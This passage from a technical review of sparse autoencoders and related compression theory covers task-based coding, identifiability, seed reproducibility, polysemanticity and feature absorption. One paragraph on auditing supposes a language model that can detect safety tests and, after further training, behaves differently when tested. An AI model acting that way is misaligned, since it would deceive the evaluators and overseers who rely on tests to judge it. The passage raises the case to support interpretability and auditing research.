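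Dubois and colleagues also tested this on images. They took CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, and trained a small compressor on its output. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the compressed codes averaged 1,350 bits per image, 1,104 times smaller than the JPEG files, which averaged about 1.49 million bits. A classifier trained on the codes got 76.3% of the labels right, compared with 76.1% for a strong model that used the uncompressed images.

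The size of the saving depends heavily on the comparison. ImageNet's JPEG files are large, and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, the saving was only sevenfold. The compressor also lowered accuracy on images of biological tissue, from 84.5% with CLIP's full output to 80.9%.

Still, the experiments show how strongly the rate depends on what the user declares irrelevant. With handwritten digits, Dubois and colleagues tried three sets of permitted changes, each removing more information than the last. The rate fell from 185 bits to 79 and then to 5.7. In the last case, any image could replace any other with the same label, so only the label had to be kept, which takes at least 3.3 bits.

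Compressing for a task has two drawbacks for interpretability. The discarded information cannot be recovered, so a code based on captions might not support a later task such as outlining the objects in a picture. The compressed representations can also be hard for people to interpret, because the theory requires only that they support the predictions.

### Two compressions, one inside the other

An SAE compresses something that a network has already compressed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, write this as two nested problems. Let x now be the network's input, h the activation, f the rest of the network and y the correct output:

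network: minimize I(X; H), subject to E[d(y, f(h))] ≤ D

SAE: minimize E[‖z‖₁], subject to E[‖h − ĥ‖²] ≤ D

The network's distortion is poor performance on its task, while the SAE's is squared error in the activation. The layer's width limits how much information it can carry, and Bereska and colleagues see superposition as the network's way of fitting more features into that limit. The SAE's problem contains neither y nor f, so an SAE can meet its distortion limit regardless of how the network uses the activation. Bereska and colleagues note that their own SAE-based measure of superposition can fail for this reason, since an SAE may reconstruct irrelevant details and miss information the computation depends on.

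The more thoroughly the network has compressed its input, the less irrelevant detail remains. If the network had kept only what its task requires, an SAE would have little else to encode, though it could still represent high-variance directions more accurately than important ones.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report that large language models do compress in this way. They tracked OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, during its initial training. Its activations first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the preceding text. The ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text moved towards 1. At 1, all the information kept about the preceding text is also information about the following text. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters showed little compression late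 in training.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe an earlier dispute about small networks trained to sort artificial data into two classes. These networks at first seemed to go through the same two phases, but other researchers then trained equally good classifiers that showed no compression. They also pointed out that a network without randomness usually loses no information about its input in the strict sense, because tiny differences between activations can still identify the input. The apparent compression came from sorting activations into bins, and reflected inputs with the same label clustering together. Conklin and colleagues use a smoother version of binning, so their results may also reflect clustering. They also approximate the surrounding text with one or a few tokens, since longer contexts rarely repeat.

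In the CLIP experiment, by contrast, Dubois and colleagues compressed CLIP's output by a further factor of 11 with little effect on performance in most of their classification tasks, so the output contained a lot of information that those tasks didn't need. CLIP's own training task may have needed some of it.

### What a code for one task leaves out

Task-based compression discards whatever the task doesn't need, which becomes a problem when the task changes. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, object to the common division between coding for machines and coding for humans. They argue that a code may discard only what lies outside its task scope, whoever receives the message. That scope includes the predictions the code must support, the errors it may make, what the encoder can observe and how the receiver may decode. For example, a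 machine that uses details too fine for people to see may need more bits than a person would.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses a number from 0 to 5, with all six values equally likely. Saying whether the number is at least 2 takes at least 0.92 bits on average. Also saying whether it is at least 3 raises the minimum to 1.46 bits. If the encoder is given only the pair that contains the number (0–1, 2–3 or 4–5), its message can still answer the original question perfectly. But the message can't distinguish 2 from 3, so the answer to the added question will be wrong at least one time in six, no matter how many bits the encoder sends.

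Furutanpey and Bunte's bird experiment shows something similar in a real network. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained separate networks to rebuild the original photographs from its activations at four late stages, minimizing squared pixel error. The task was to tell apart two blue birds, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. A chestnut wing patch helps distinguish them, and it became fainter in the pictures rebuilt from later stages.

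At the last stage, classifiers trained on the activations identified the bird species correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for classifiers trained on the rebuilt pictures. ResNet-50's ImageNet decisions did not change, because its remaining layers still received the original activations. The test had only 60 photographs, so the gap amounts to six or seven of them. Still, the result shows that a representation can fully support the network's usual decisions while a reconstruction from it loses a detail needed for another task.

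A larger experiment changed only what a code had to preserve. Furutanpey and Bunte trained one set of image codes to keep 30 broad categories apart, and another to keep both those and 240 narrow categories apart. The codes trained only on broad categories used about 0.20 bits per pixel, but their accuracy on the narrow categories fell by more than the allowed five percentage points. The codes trained on both used about 0.27 bits per pixel and stayed within that limit.

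Training a code for one task doesn't always remove the information that other tasks need. In another test, Furutanpey and Bunte trained codes to preserve a network's scores for 20 broad categories. In one setting, an existing classifier for 100 narrow categories reached only 41% accuracy on the decoded data. After they retrained it on that data, it reached 60%, close to the 63% possible without compression. The narrow distinctions had survived even though the training objective didn't reward keeping them, so failing to read information from a code doesn't prove that it is missing.

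For interpretability, this matters most when someone audits a model for problems that have not yet appeared. Suppose a language model's activations encode whether a text looks like a safety test, but this information does not affect its answers. A decomposition that keeps only what affects current outputs need not include a latent for it. If further training later makes the model behave differently during tests, an auditor may want to know whether the model could already detect them before that training. The old decomposition might include such a latent by luck, as in the experiment with narrow categories, but its objective would not guarantee it.

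A task-based measure can also miss concepts that affect the output if they matter only rarely. If leaving out a concept adds 5 bits on one token in 10,000, the average increase is 0.0005 bits per token. A measure averaged over ordinary text would hardly reflect this, much as explained variance hardly reflects a rare concept. An auditor could give more weight to the inputs where the concept matters, but would first have to suspect which inputs those are.

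The choice of Y matters even for common concepts. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" both make "Paris" very likely. If Y is only the next token, a code can lose the difference between text about capitals and text about landmarks. The code has to keep more of that difference if Y is the next hundred tokens, because the two texts may continue differently.

Squared error has the advantage of not being tied to any task. A perfect reconstruction would serve every future question, but real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, and minimizing squared error then drops the weakest directions first. One compromise is to limit both reconstruction error and task error, as Liu, Zhang and Poor do, though this takes more bits. Dubois and colleagues suggest also keeping an original copy of the data. For a language model, this would mean keeping the model itself, or its activations,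 so that researchers can train a new decomposition when the questions change.

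## Can equally good reconstructions contain different concepts?

Squared error and the task-based measures do not depend on how a code divides its information among latents, so two codes can score the same while representing different concepts.

### Exact cases

Suppose that a code has one latent for French text and one for legal text. A second code keeps the latent for French but replaces the other with a latent that is on when the text is French or legal but not both. A receiver can still work out whether the text is legal. If the French latent is off, the other latent gives the answer, and if it is on, the answer is the reverse. Mutual information is therefore the same for both codes, as for any reversible rewriting g of a code Z:

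I(X; g(Z)) = I(X; Z) and I(g(Z); Y) = I(Z; Y)

Here X is the input and Y is any outcome.

An SAE's decoder only adds atoms together, which rules out that recoding but not others. Take two concepts with strengths a and b and directions d₁ and d₂:

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = (a + b)·d₁ + b·(d₂ − d₁)

The left side has one latent for each concept. On the right, the first latent is on whenever either concept is present, and the second atom is the difference between the two directions. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, the code Mz with the atoms DM⁻¹ gives the same reconstruction as the code z with the atoms D, so the explained variance is also the same. In the two-concept example, L0 differs only if the second concept sometimes occurs alone, because the right side then needs two latents instead of one.

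Weight decompositions have an even simpler version of this problem. For any matrix A of the same shape as a layer's weights W,

W = A + (W − A)

A weight matrix W can be split into any matrix A of the same size and the remainder, W − A. Even if the numbers in A are random or come from an unrelated network, the two parts add up to W exactly and together give the right output for every input. Requiring the parts to be simple still leaves many exact decompositions. The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one, which means that their output lies along one direction and depends only on the input's component along one direction. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each axis, and any other pair of perpendicular axes works equally well. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that its parts are useful concepts, so researchers also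 look for components of which only a few matter for any one input.

Sparsity also has a degenerate case, the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about. A finite version gives every training activation its own latent, with an atom of length one that points in the activation's direction. The encoder uses these atoms as its rows and keeps only the largest latent. For a training activation x, the largest latent is the one made for x, because no other atom has a larger dot product with x. That latent's strength is the length of x, so the SAE reconstructs all its training data exactly with an L0 of 1, and each latent means something like "this token in this passage".

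A limit on width rules out a decomposition with as many latents as training activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a milder case with three colours and three shapes. One SAE has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. Another has nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only its "blue square" latent. Both can reconstruct perfectly, but the second scores better on L0 because it uses fewer latents per input.

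### Independence is not enough

In disentanglement, researchers try to recover the separate factors behind unlabeled data. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that requiring the latents to be statistically independent does not identify the right ones without further assumptions.

Suppose two independent factors, u₁ and u₂, have standard bell-curve distributions. Rotating them by 45° gives (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which are also independent and have the same distributions, but each mixes both original factors. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same data from the new pair, so no amount of data can determine which pair was the original. The same ambiguity arises for independent factors with other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and stretch back.

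The theorem assumes that the researcher sees only the data, and it does not restrict how the factors produce that data. An SAE does restrict this, because its decoder is linear and only a few latents may be active. If only u₁ is active, with strength 1, the rotated code is (0.71, 0.71), which has two active latents instead of one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to SAEs, though *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes a similar problem in them. The theorem does imply that an SAE must rely on sparsity to single out one solution.

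### When sparsity gives a unique answer

Even when the dictionary is known, an activation can have more than one code. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on activations with 768 dimensions. Without a limit on how many atoms are active, infinitely many codes rebuild any given activation, because 4,096 strengths have to match only 768 numbers. If at most k atoms can be active, two different codes for the same activation would differ by a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. The code is therefore unique if no combination of 2k or fewer atoms adds up to zero.

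Atoms that point in clearly different directions are less likely to cancel. By a classical theorem, if no two atoms have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, then a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents is sparser than any other code that gives the same reconstruction. But with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.0325. The theorem therefore covers codes with at most 15 active latents, and does not apply to these SAEs, which used 40.

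Theorists therefore use a weaker condition, the restricted isometry property, under which decoding any sufficiently sparse code roughly preserves its length. Dictionaries of random directions usually have this property if the space has enough dimensions for the number of active latents. Checking it for a trained dictionary would require testing far too many combinations of latents, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data.

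When the dictionary is unknown too, the data must also contain varied combinations of concepts. Suppose some activations contain only French and legal text, at many different strengths, so that they fill out a plane. Others contain only French and sports, and fill out a second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for French. If French never occurred without legal text, there would be no second plane. If the strengths of French and legal text always had the same ratio, the first group of activations would form a line instead of a plane.

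Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents, if four conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with a low error.
- Atoms that occur together satisfy the approximate isometry condition.
- No two latents always occur together, and any latent can be the only one that two inputs share.
- The strengths in each combination vary freely enough, and there is enough data to see this.

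The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, so low error is evidence for a dictionary, but only when the other three conditions also hold.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) also compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most K atoms from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination of K atoms occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can reconstruct all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2K.

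The uniqueness result depends heavily on the assumption that the strengths of concepts vary freely. The blue square example seems to contradict the result, because a larger dictionary used one active latent instead of two. But that example works only if blue and square always have the same relative strength. If their strengths vary separately, the activations fill a plane, and a "blue square" latent covers only one line in it, so no finite number of such latents can fill the plane.

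### Conditions that language models may break

Many concepts come in hierarchies. For example, any text about potatoes is also about food. Let the first concept in the equation above be food and the second potatoes. The right side then has no more active latents than the left, so sparsity doesn't favor either one. Peng and colleagues point out that each latent still fires on the same inputs in both codes, and they prove that a good enough SAE recovers these firing patterns under further assumptions. But the atoms differ, because adding d₂ to an activation adds the potato concept, while adding d₂ − d₁ also subtracts the food concept.

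Related concepts may also crowd into a few dimensions, where their atoms can cancel each other. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary concepts and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different random starting values found the 80 ordinary concepts almost every time. An atom found in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself.

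Real SAEs also have sizable reconstruction errors, and no dataset contains every combination of concepts. The linear representation hypothesis may be wrong too, and Peng and colleagues concede that a reader could take the strength of their theorem's conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

Even if every training run learned the same dictionary, the runs could still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that the correct dictionary and an exact reconstruction do not guarantee the correct latents.

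### Retraining with a different seed

If the conditions for uniqueness held, retraining an SAE should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired the latents of two SAEs with an algorithm that maximizes their average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's rows and once with the atoms. A pair counted as shared if both matchings produced it and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45°. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

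Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would have had no latent for this concept.

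Overlap fell as SAEs became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on strengths than for TopK SAEs. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, Paulo and Belrose attributed the incomplete overlap to the loss's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Training can reach different optima depending on where it starts.

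Gerasimov and colleagues went further and trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar atom appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. An average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and widths differ, and a match here required only a similar atom, not a similar encoder row as well. All the SAEs below had 16,384 latents, and JumpReLU is a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold:

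| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The SAEs in the last two rows have the same explained variance, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable latents as the other. The most reproducible SAE has the worst reconstruction. Someone who picks the SAE with the highest explained variance from this table could easily get the least reproducible one.

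Better training may make SAEs more consistent between runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to report this consistency alongside reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues cite them as arguing that TopK dictionaries are stable. Nelson and colleagues also designed an SAE to meet their uniqueness conditions, using an encoder that refines its code in several steps. On artificial data with known atoms, it worked almost perfectly, and separately trained SAEs agreed on nearly all active latents. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four they tried but the least similar dictionaries. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but the data may also violate the conditions.

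### Reconstruction settles first

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the similarity between dictionaries during training with the similarity between random ones. The random baseline is well above zero because each atom is matched to the most similar of thousands. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between trained dictionaries was within 1.5% of that baseline.

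*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a companion study by Bright Liu, followed SAEs on a small network trained to do arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It leveled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random baseline. A flat loss curve is therefore a poor reason to stop training when the goal is a reproducible dictionary. However, in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, even very long training left about 8% of latents unstable.

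The amount of training data can also change which latents an SAE learns, with little effect on reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction, measured by how well the language model still predicted the next token, but many of their latents were different. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK-style SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

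These figures have no clear maximum to be compared with, since even two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations would not match completely. They may also be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random values. The paper also proves that dictionaries converge as data grows, but the proof assumes that there is only one best dictionary, which is the point in dispute.

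### The search for canonical units

Many researchers hoped SAEs would find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete (no concept is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller SAEs are complete by moving latents into them from larger SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 layer. Adding a latent that had no close match in the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 latents had nothing like it. Other latents overlapped with those already in the smaller SAE and reduced the error only when they replaced the existing ones.

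To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rewrote each atom as a sum of about four of 2,304 new directions. The directions for the Albert Einstein atom included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

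This shows that many latents have readable parts, and in that sense are not atomic. It is weaker evidence that those parts are more basic units of the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and because it is also a sparse reconstruction, it is open to the same doubts as the SAE it was meant to test. Einstein's direction might lie near the one for scientists because the two concepts are related, even if the network never builds one from the other.

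Peng and colleagues defend the idea of canonical units. Their theory predicts that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will find the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of atoms matched, while the match rate for principal components was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

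They also found that some splitting reverses. A latent for words beginning with "a" became worse at detecting them as the SAE grew, because narrower latents such as "ab" and "ap" detected some of those words instead. A good latent for "a" returned in still larger SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active latents, which suggests that too strict a sparsity constraint had caused it.

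These results and the low overlap between seeds may both hold because common latents are close to canonical while the many rare ones are not. This would fit the findings that common latents were more likely to persist in Peng and colleagues' SAEs, and that unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs. But a 70% match at a 45° angle leaves much room for differences, and the two embedding models may not be typical of the layers inside a text-generating model.

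### Could several dictionaries all be right?

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Two different dictionaries need not contradict each other. One map can give positions by north and east, another by northeast and northwest, and both are correct because anyone can convert between them. This argument applies to SAEs only if we can similarly convert between their dictionaries.

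Gerasimov and colleagues found that the dictionaries largely cover the same part of activation space. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable atoms described another SAE's unstable atoms almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. This supports the idea that SAEs trained from different seeds often use different axes for the same space. However, by the paper's measure of dimension, that space takes up about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so sharing it is fairly loose agreement.

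The dictionaries' matched latents would also have to be active on the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, then divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either, and got 0.40. With 40 active latents in each SAE, about 23 would be shared. The other 17 in each might represent the same information differently, but confirming that would require finding a mapping between them.

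Finally, the evidence is more reassuring about whether the SAEs share the latents that matter to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable ones four times as large to make up for their rarer firing. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. So the SAEs differed mostly in latents with little average effect, many of them for word fragments or punctuation. However, a latent that fires rarely can have little average effect and still matter to an auditor.

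Researchers can therefore test a claim based on an SAE by checking whether it holds across training seeds. The claim that a layer encodes whether the text is French should hold for any seed, but the claim that the model has twelve separate concepts for legal text may hold for only one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, so in this case selecting reproducible latents barely reduced reconstruction quality.

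Agreement between runs still doesn't prove that a latent matches a concept. If the training objective rewards mixing concepts, every run may learn the same mixture. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that sparse reconstruction can reward merging and splitting concepts even with unlimited data and no fault in the encoder or training.

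## Why can the best sparse code mix concepts?

A dictionary that mixes concepts can have both lower error and fewer active latents than the true dictionary, so a better optimizer or more training would not necessarily recover the true concepts. Researchers had already worked out a similar conflict in image compression.

### A third demand on compressed images

A compressed photograph can have a low squared error and still look unnatural, for example because it is blurred. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a limit on this to Shannon's problem. They compare the distribution of the original images, p_X, with the distribution of the reconstructions, p_X̂. If the two are identical, the reconstructions are statistically indistinguishable from originals, even if individual images differ from their sources. The rate-distortion-perception function is the lowest rate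 that satisfies both limits:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), over all rules p(x̂ | x) with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here δ is a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose a source produces a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 otherwise. A receiver who gets no message makes the fewest errors by always answering 0, which is wrong 10% of the time. But a stream of only 0s does not match the source's statistics. To match them, the receiver has to answer 1 at random 10% of the time, which raises the error to 18%. To keep the error at or below 5%, the sender needs at least 0.18 bits per value, or 0.22 bits if the output must also match the source's statistics (perfect perceptual quality).

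A stricter perception limit can never lower the required rate, because it only removes codes from the available set. Blau and Michaeli also proved, under a mild condition, that requiring perfect perceptual quality strictly raises the rate for at least some levels of distortion. For squared error, they showed that perfect perceptual quality at most doubles the error at a given rate. They warn that comparing compressors by their rate-distortion curves alone can be misleading, because the one with the worse curve may produce better pictures.

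### Polysemanticity as the third demand

Mencattini and colleagues apply the same idea to SAEs, replacing perceptual quality with polysemanticity. Unlike perceptual quality, which depends only on the reconstructions, polysemanticity depends on the atoms, which the reconstructions do not determine. Measuring it therefore requires known concepts. They assume that each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, all at strength 1.

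For each atom, the measure takes the cosine similarity with every concept, squares the largest and subtracts it from 1. It then averages over the m atoms:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ [1 − max_ℓ cos²(atom i, concept ℓ)]

An atom that points along a single concept scores 0. An equal mixture of n perpendicular concepts scores 1 − 1/n, so a mixture of two scores 0.5. The measure is deliberately narrow, so a dictionary whose atoms all represent the same concept gets a perfect score of 0 even though it lacks all the others.

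The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function R*(D₀, P₀) is the lowest L0 that any SAE in a chosen class can reach with an error of at most D₀ and a polysemanticity of at most P₀. The paper's monotonicity theorem shows that this L0 can't fall when either limit becomes stricter. The same holds for the lowest error at a fixed L0. As in the proof for images, the reason is that a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from.

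The theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it is weak because it allows the price of monosemanticity to be zero. Mencattini and colleagues claim more than the theorem proves when they write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", though they acknowledge a few lines later that the price can be zero for some data.

To calculate the price, they add four assumptions:

- The concepts' directions are perpendicular to each other. This excludes superposition, which is the main reason for using SAEs.
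- The encoder and decoder have no biases or offsets.
- In a fully monosemantic SAE, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. The paper proves that, given the other assumptions, this does not make the best monosemantic SAE any worse.
- Every atom is a sum of whole concepts. An atom can be A, B or A + B, but not A plus a tenth of B.

The squared error then becomes a count of the concepts that are missing from the reconstruction or wrongly added to it. In a monosemantic code that never adds an absent concept, each concept present either activates one latent or adds one unit of error. Averaging over inputs gives

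D + R = expected number of active concepts

where D is the error and R is L0. Such a code can reduce its error only by activating more latents, at a rate of one for one. An atom for A + B escapes this rule, because a single active latent removes two units of error.

### A case with three concepts

Take three concepts that occur with these probabilities:

| None | A only | B only | C only | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
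|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A is present on 45% of inputs, B on 50% and C on 35%, so an average input contains 1.30 concepts. The SAE has two atoms and may use both at once. A monosemantic dictionary must leave out one concept, and its error is the probability that this concept is present. The alternative dictionary has a joint atom for A + B, which fires when both are present, and an atom for C.

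| Atoms | Error | L0 | Error + L0 | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0 |
| A + B and C | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The joint atom fails only when A or B occurs without the other, which happens on 25% of inputs. The mixed dictionary therefore has a lower error than any monosemantic one and uses fewer latents. A researcher who compared the four dictionaries by error and L0 would pick it.

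In this setting, the dictionary with the joint atom does better than the one with B and C if A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B (here 70%). It does better than the one with A and C if B is present in more than half of the inputs that contain A (here 78%). It does better than the one with A and B if inputs with exactly one of A and B are rarer than inputs with C.

A wider SAE could give each of the three concepts its own atom. With at most two atoms active at once, its error would be only 0.05, but its L0 would be 1.25. By the identity above, a monosemantic code with the mixed dictionary's error of 0.25 would still need an L0 of at least 1.05, compared with 0.70 for the mixed dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues call this additional L0 a rate tax.

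For a fixed number of atoms, there is no limit like the factor of two for images on how much larger a monosemantic dictionary's error can be than a mixed one's. If A and B always occurred together, the mixed dictionary would have no error, while every monosemantic dictionary with two atoms would still miss a concept.

The example depends on perpendicular concepts and whole-concept atoms, but the general pattern may not depend on them. Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, so the directions had to overlap, and added a penalty for mixing concepts. Stricter limits on polysemanticity again led to higher error or higher L0.

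### Three ways to save

Researchers had found several kinds of faulty latents in SAEs before this theory. Three of them are easiest to understand by what they save:

| Failure | What it saves | What goes wrong | Gets worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Active latents | A general concept has no latent of its own | Wider, sparser SAEs |
| Feature absorption | Active latents | A general latent stays off in some cases it should cover | Wider, sparser SAEs |
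| Feature hedging | Reconstruction error | Atoms contain parts of other concepts | Narrower SAEs |

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates splitting with punctuation. An SAE with latents for "punctuation mark" and "comma" activates both to represent a comma. If each kind of mark instead has its own latent, and its atom includes the general punctuation direction, one active latent is enough. The reconstruction is just as good, but no latent stands for punctuation in general, even though the language model may use that concept.

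Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Combining the two gives a detector for the letter. The more serious problem is a latent that seems to cover a whole concept but misses some instances of it.

### How absorption works

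Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with latents for both concepts should activate both on "short". Let A be the direction for "starts with S" and B the direction for "short", at right angles and of length one. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a dial δ that runs from 0 to 1:

| Latent | Encoder row | Atom | Strength on the input A + B |
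|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | A − δB | A | 1 − δ |
| "Short" | B | B + δA | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)A + (B + δA) = A + B, which is exact for every δ. Other words that start with S contain A without B, and their reconstruction is exact too. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for every δ. The strengths on "short" sum to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest at δ = 1. At that value, the latent for "starts with S" is off on "short", and the latent for "short" contributes both A and B.

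If A is present on 25% of inputs and B on 5%, full absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the atom B + δA to be longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid. If atoms must have length 1, the strength of the "short" latent has to rise to 1.41, but the total strength on "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41.

SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. With four independent concepts and four latents, Chanin and colleagues recovered every concept. When a specific concept could occur only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stayed off whenever the specific concept was present. Absorption was partial when the general concept's strength varied. In one sample where that strength was 1, its latent fired at 0.22 to correct what the specific latent supplied. In another, where the strength was 0.75, it didn't fire at all. TopK SAEs also showed absorption,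 although they have no penalty on strengths. Leaving one latent off frees a place for another, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

In the experiment on a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a word. They chose this task because the right answers are known. The prompts gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the letter from the activation, and then looked for the SAE latent that best matched it.

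In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent clearly matched "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it.

Another latent fired on variants of "short". Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But this latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the atom before switching the latent off, the effect was no longer significant. So the information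 about the letter had moved into the latent for "short".

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The measured rates are probably too low, since the count includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. However, first letters are an unusually clear hierarchy, and these rates may not carry over to concepts with vaguer boundaries.

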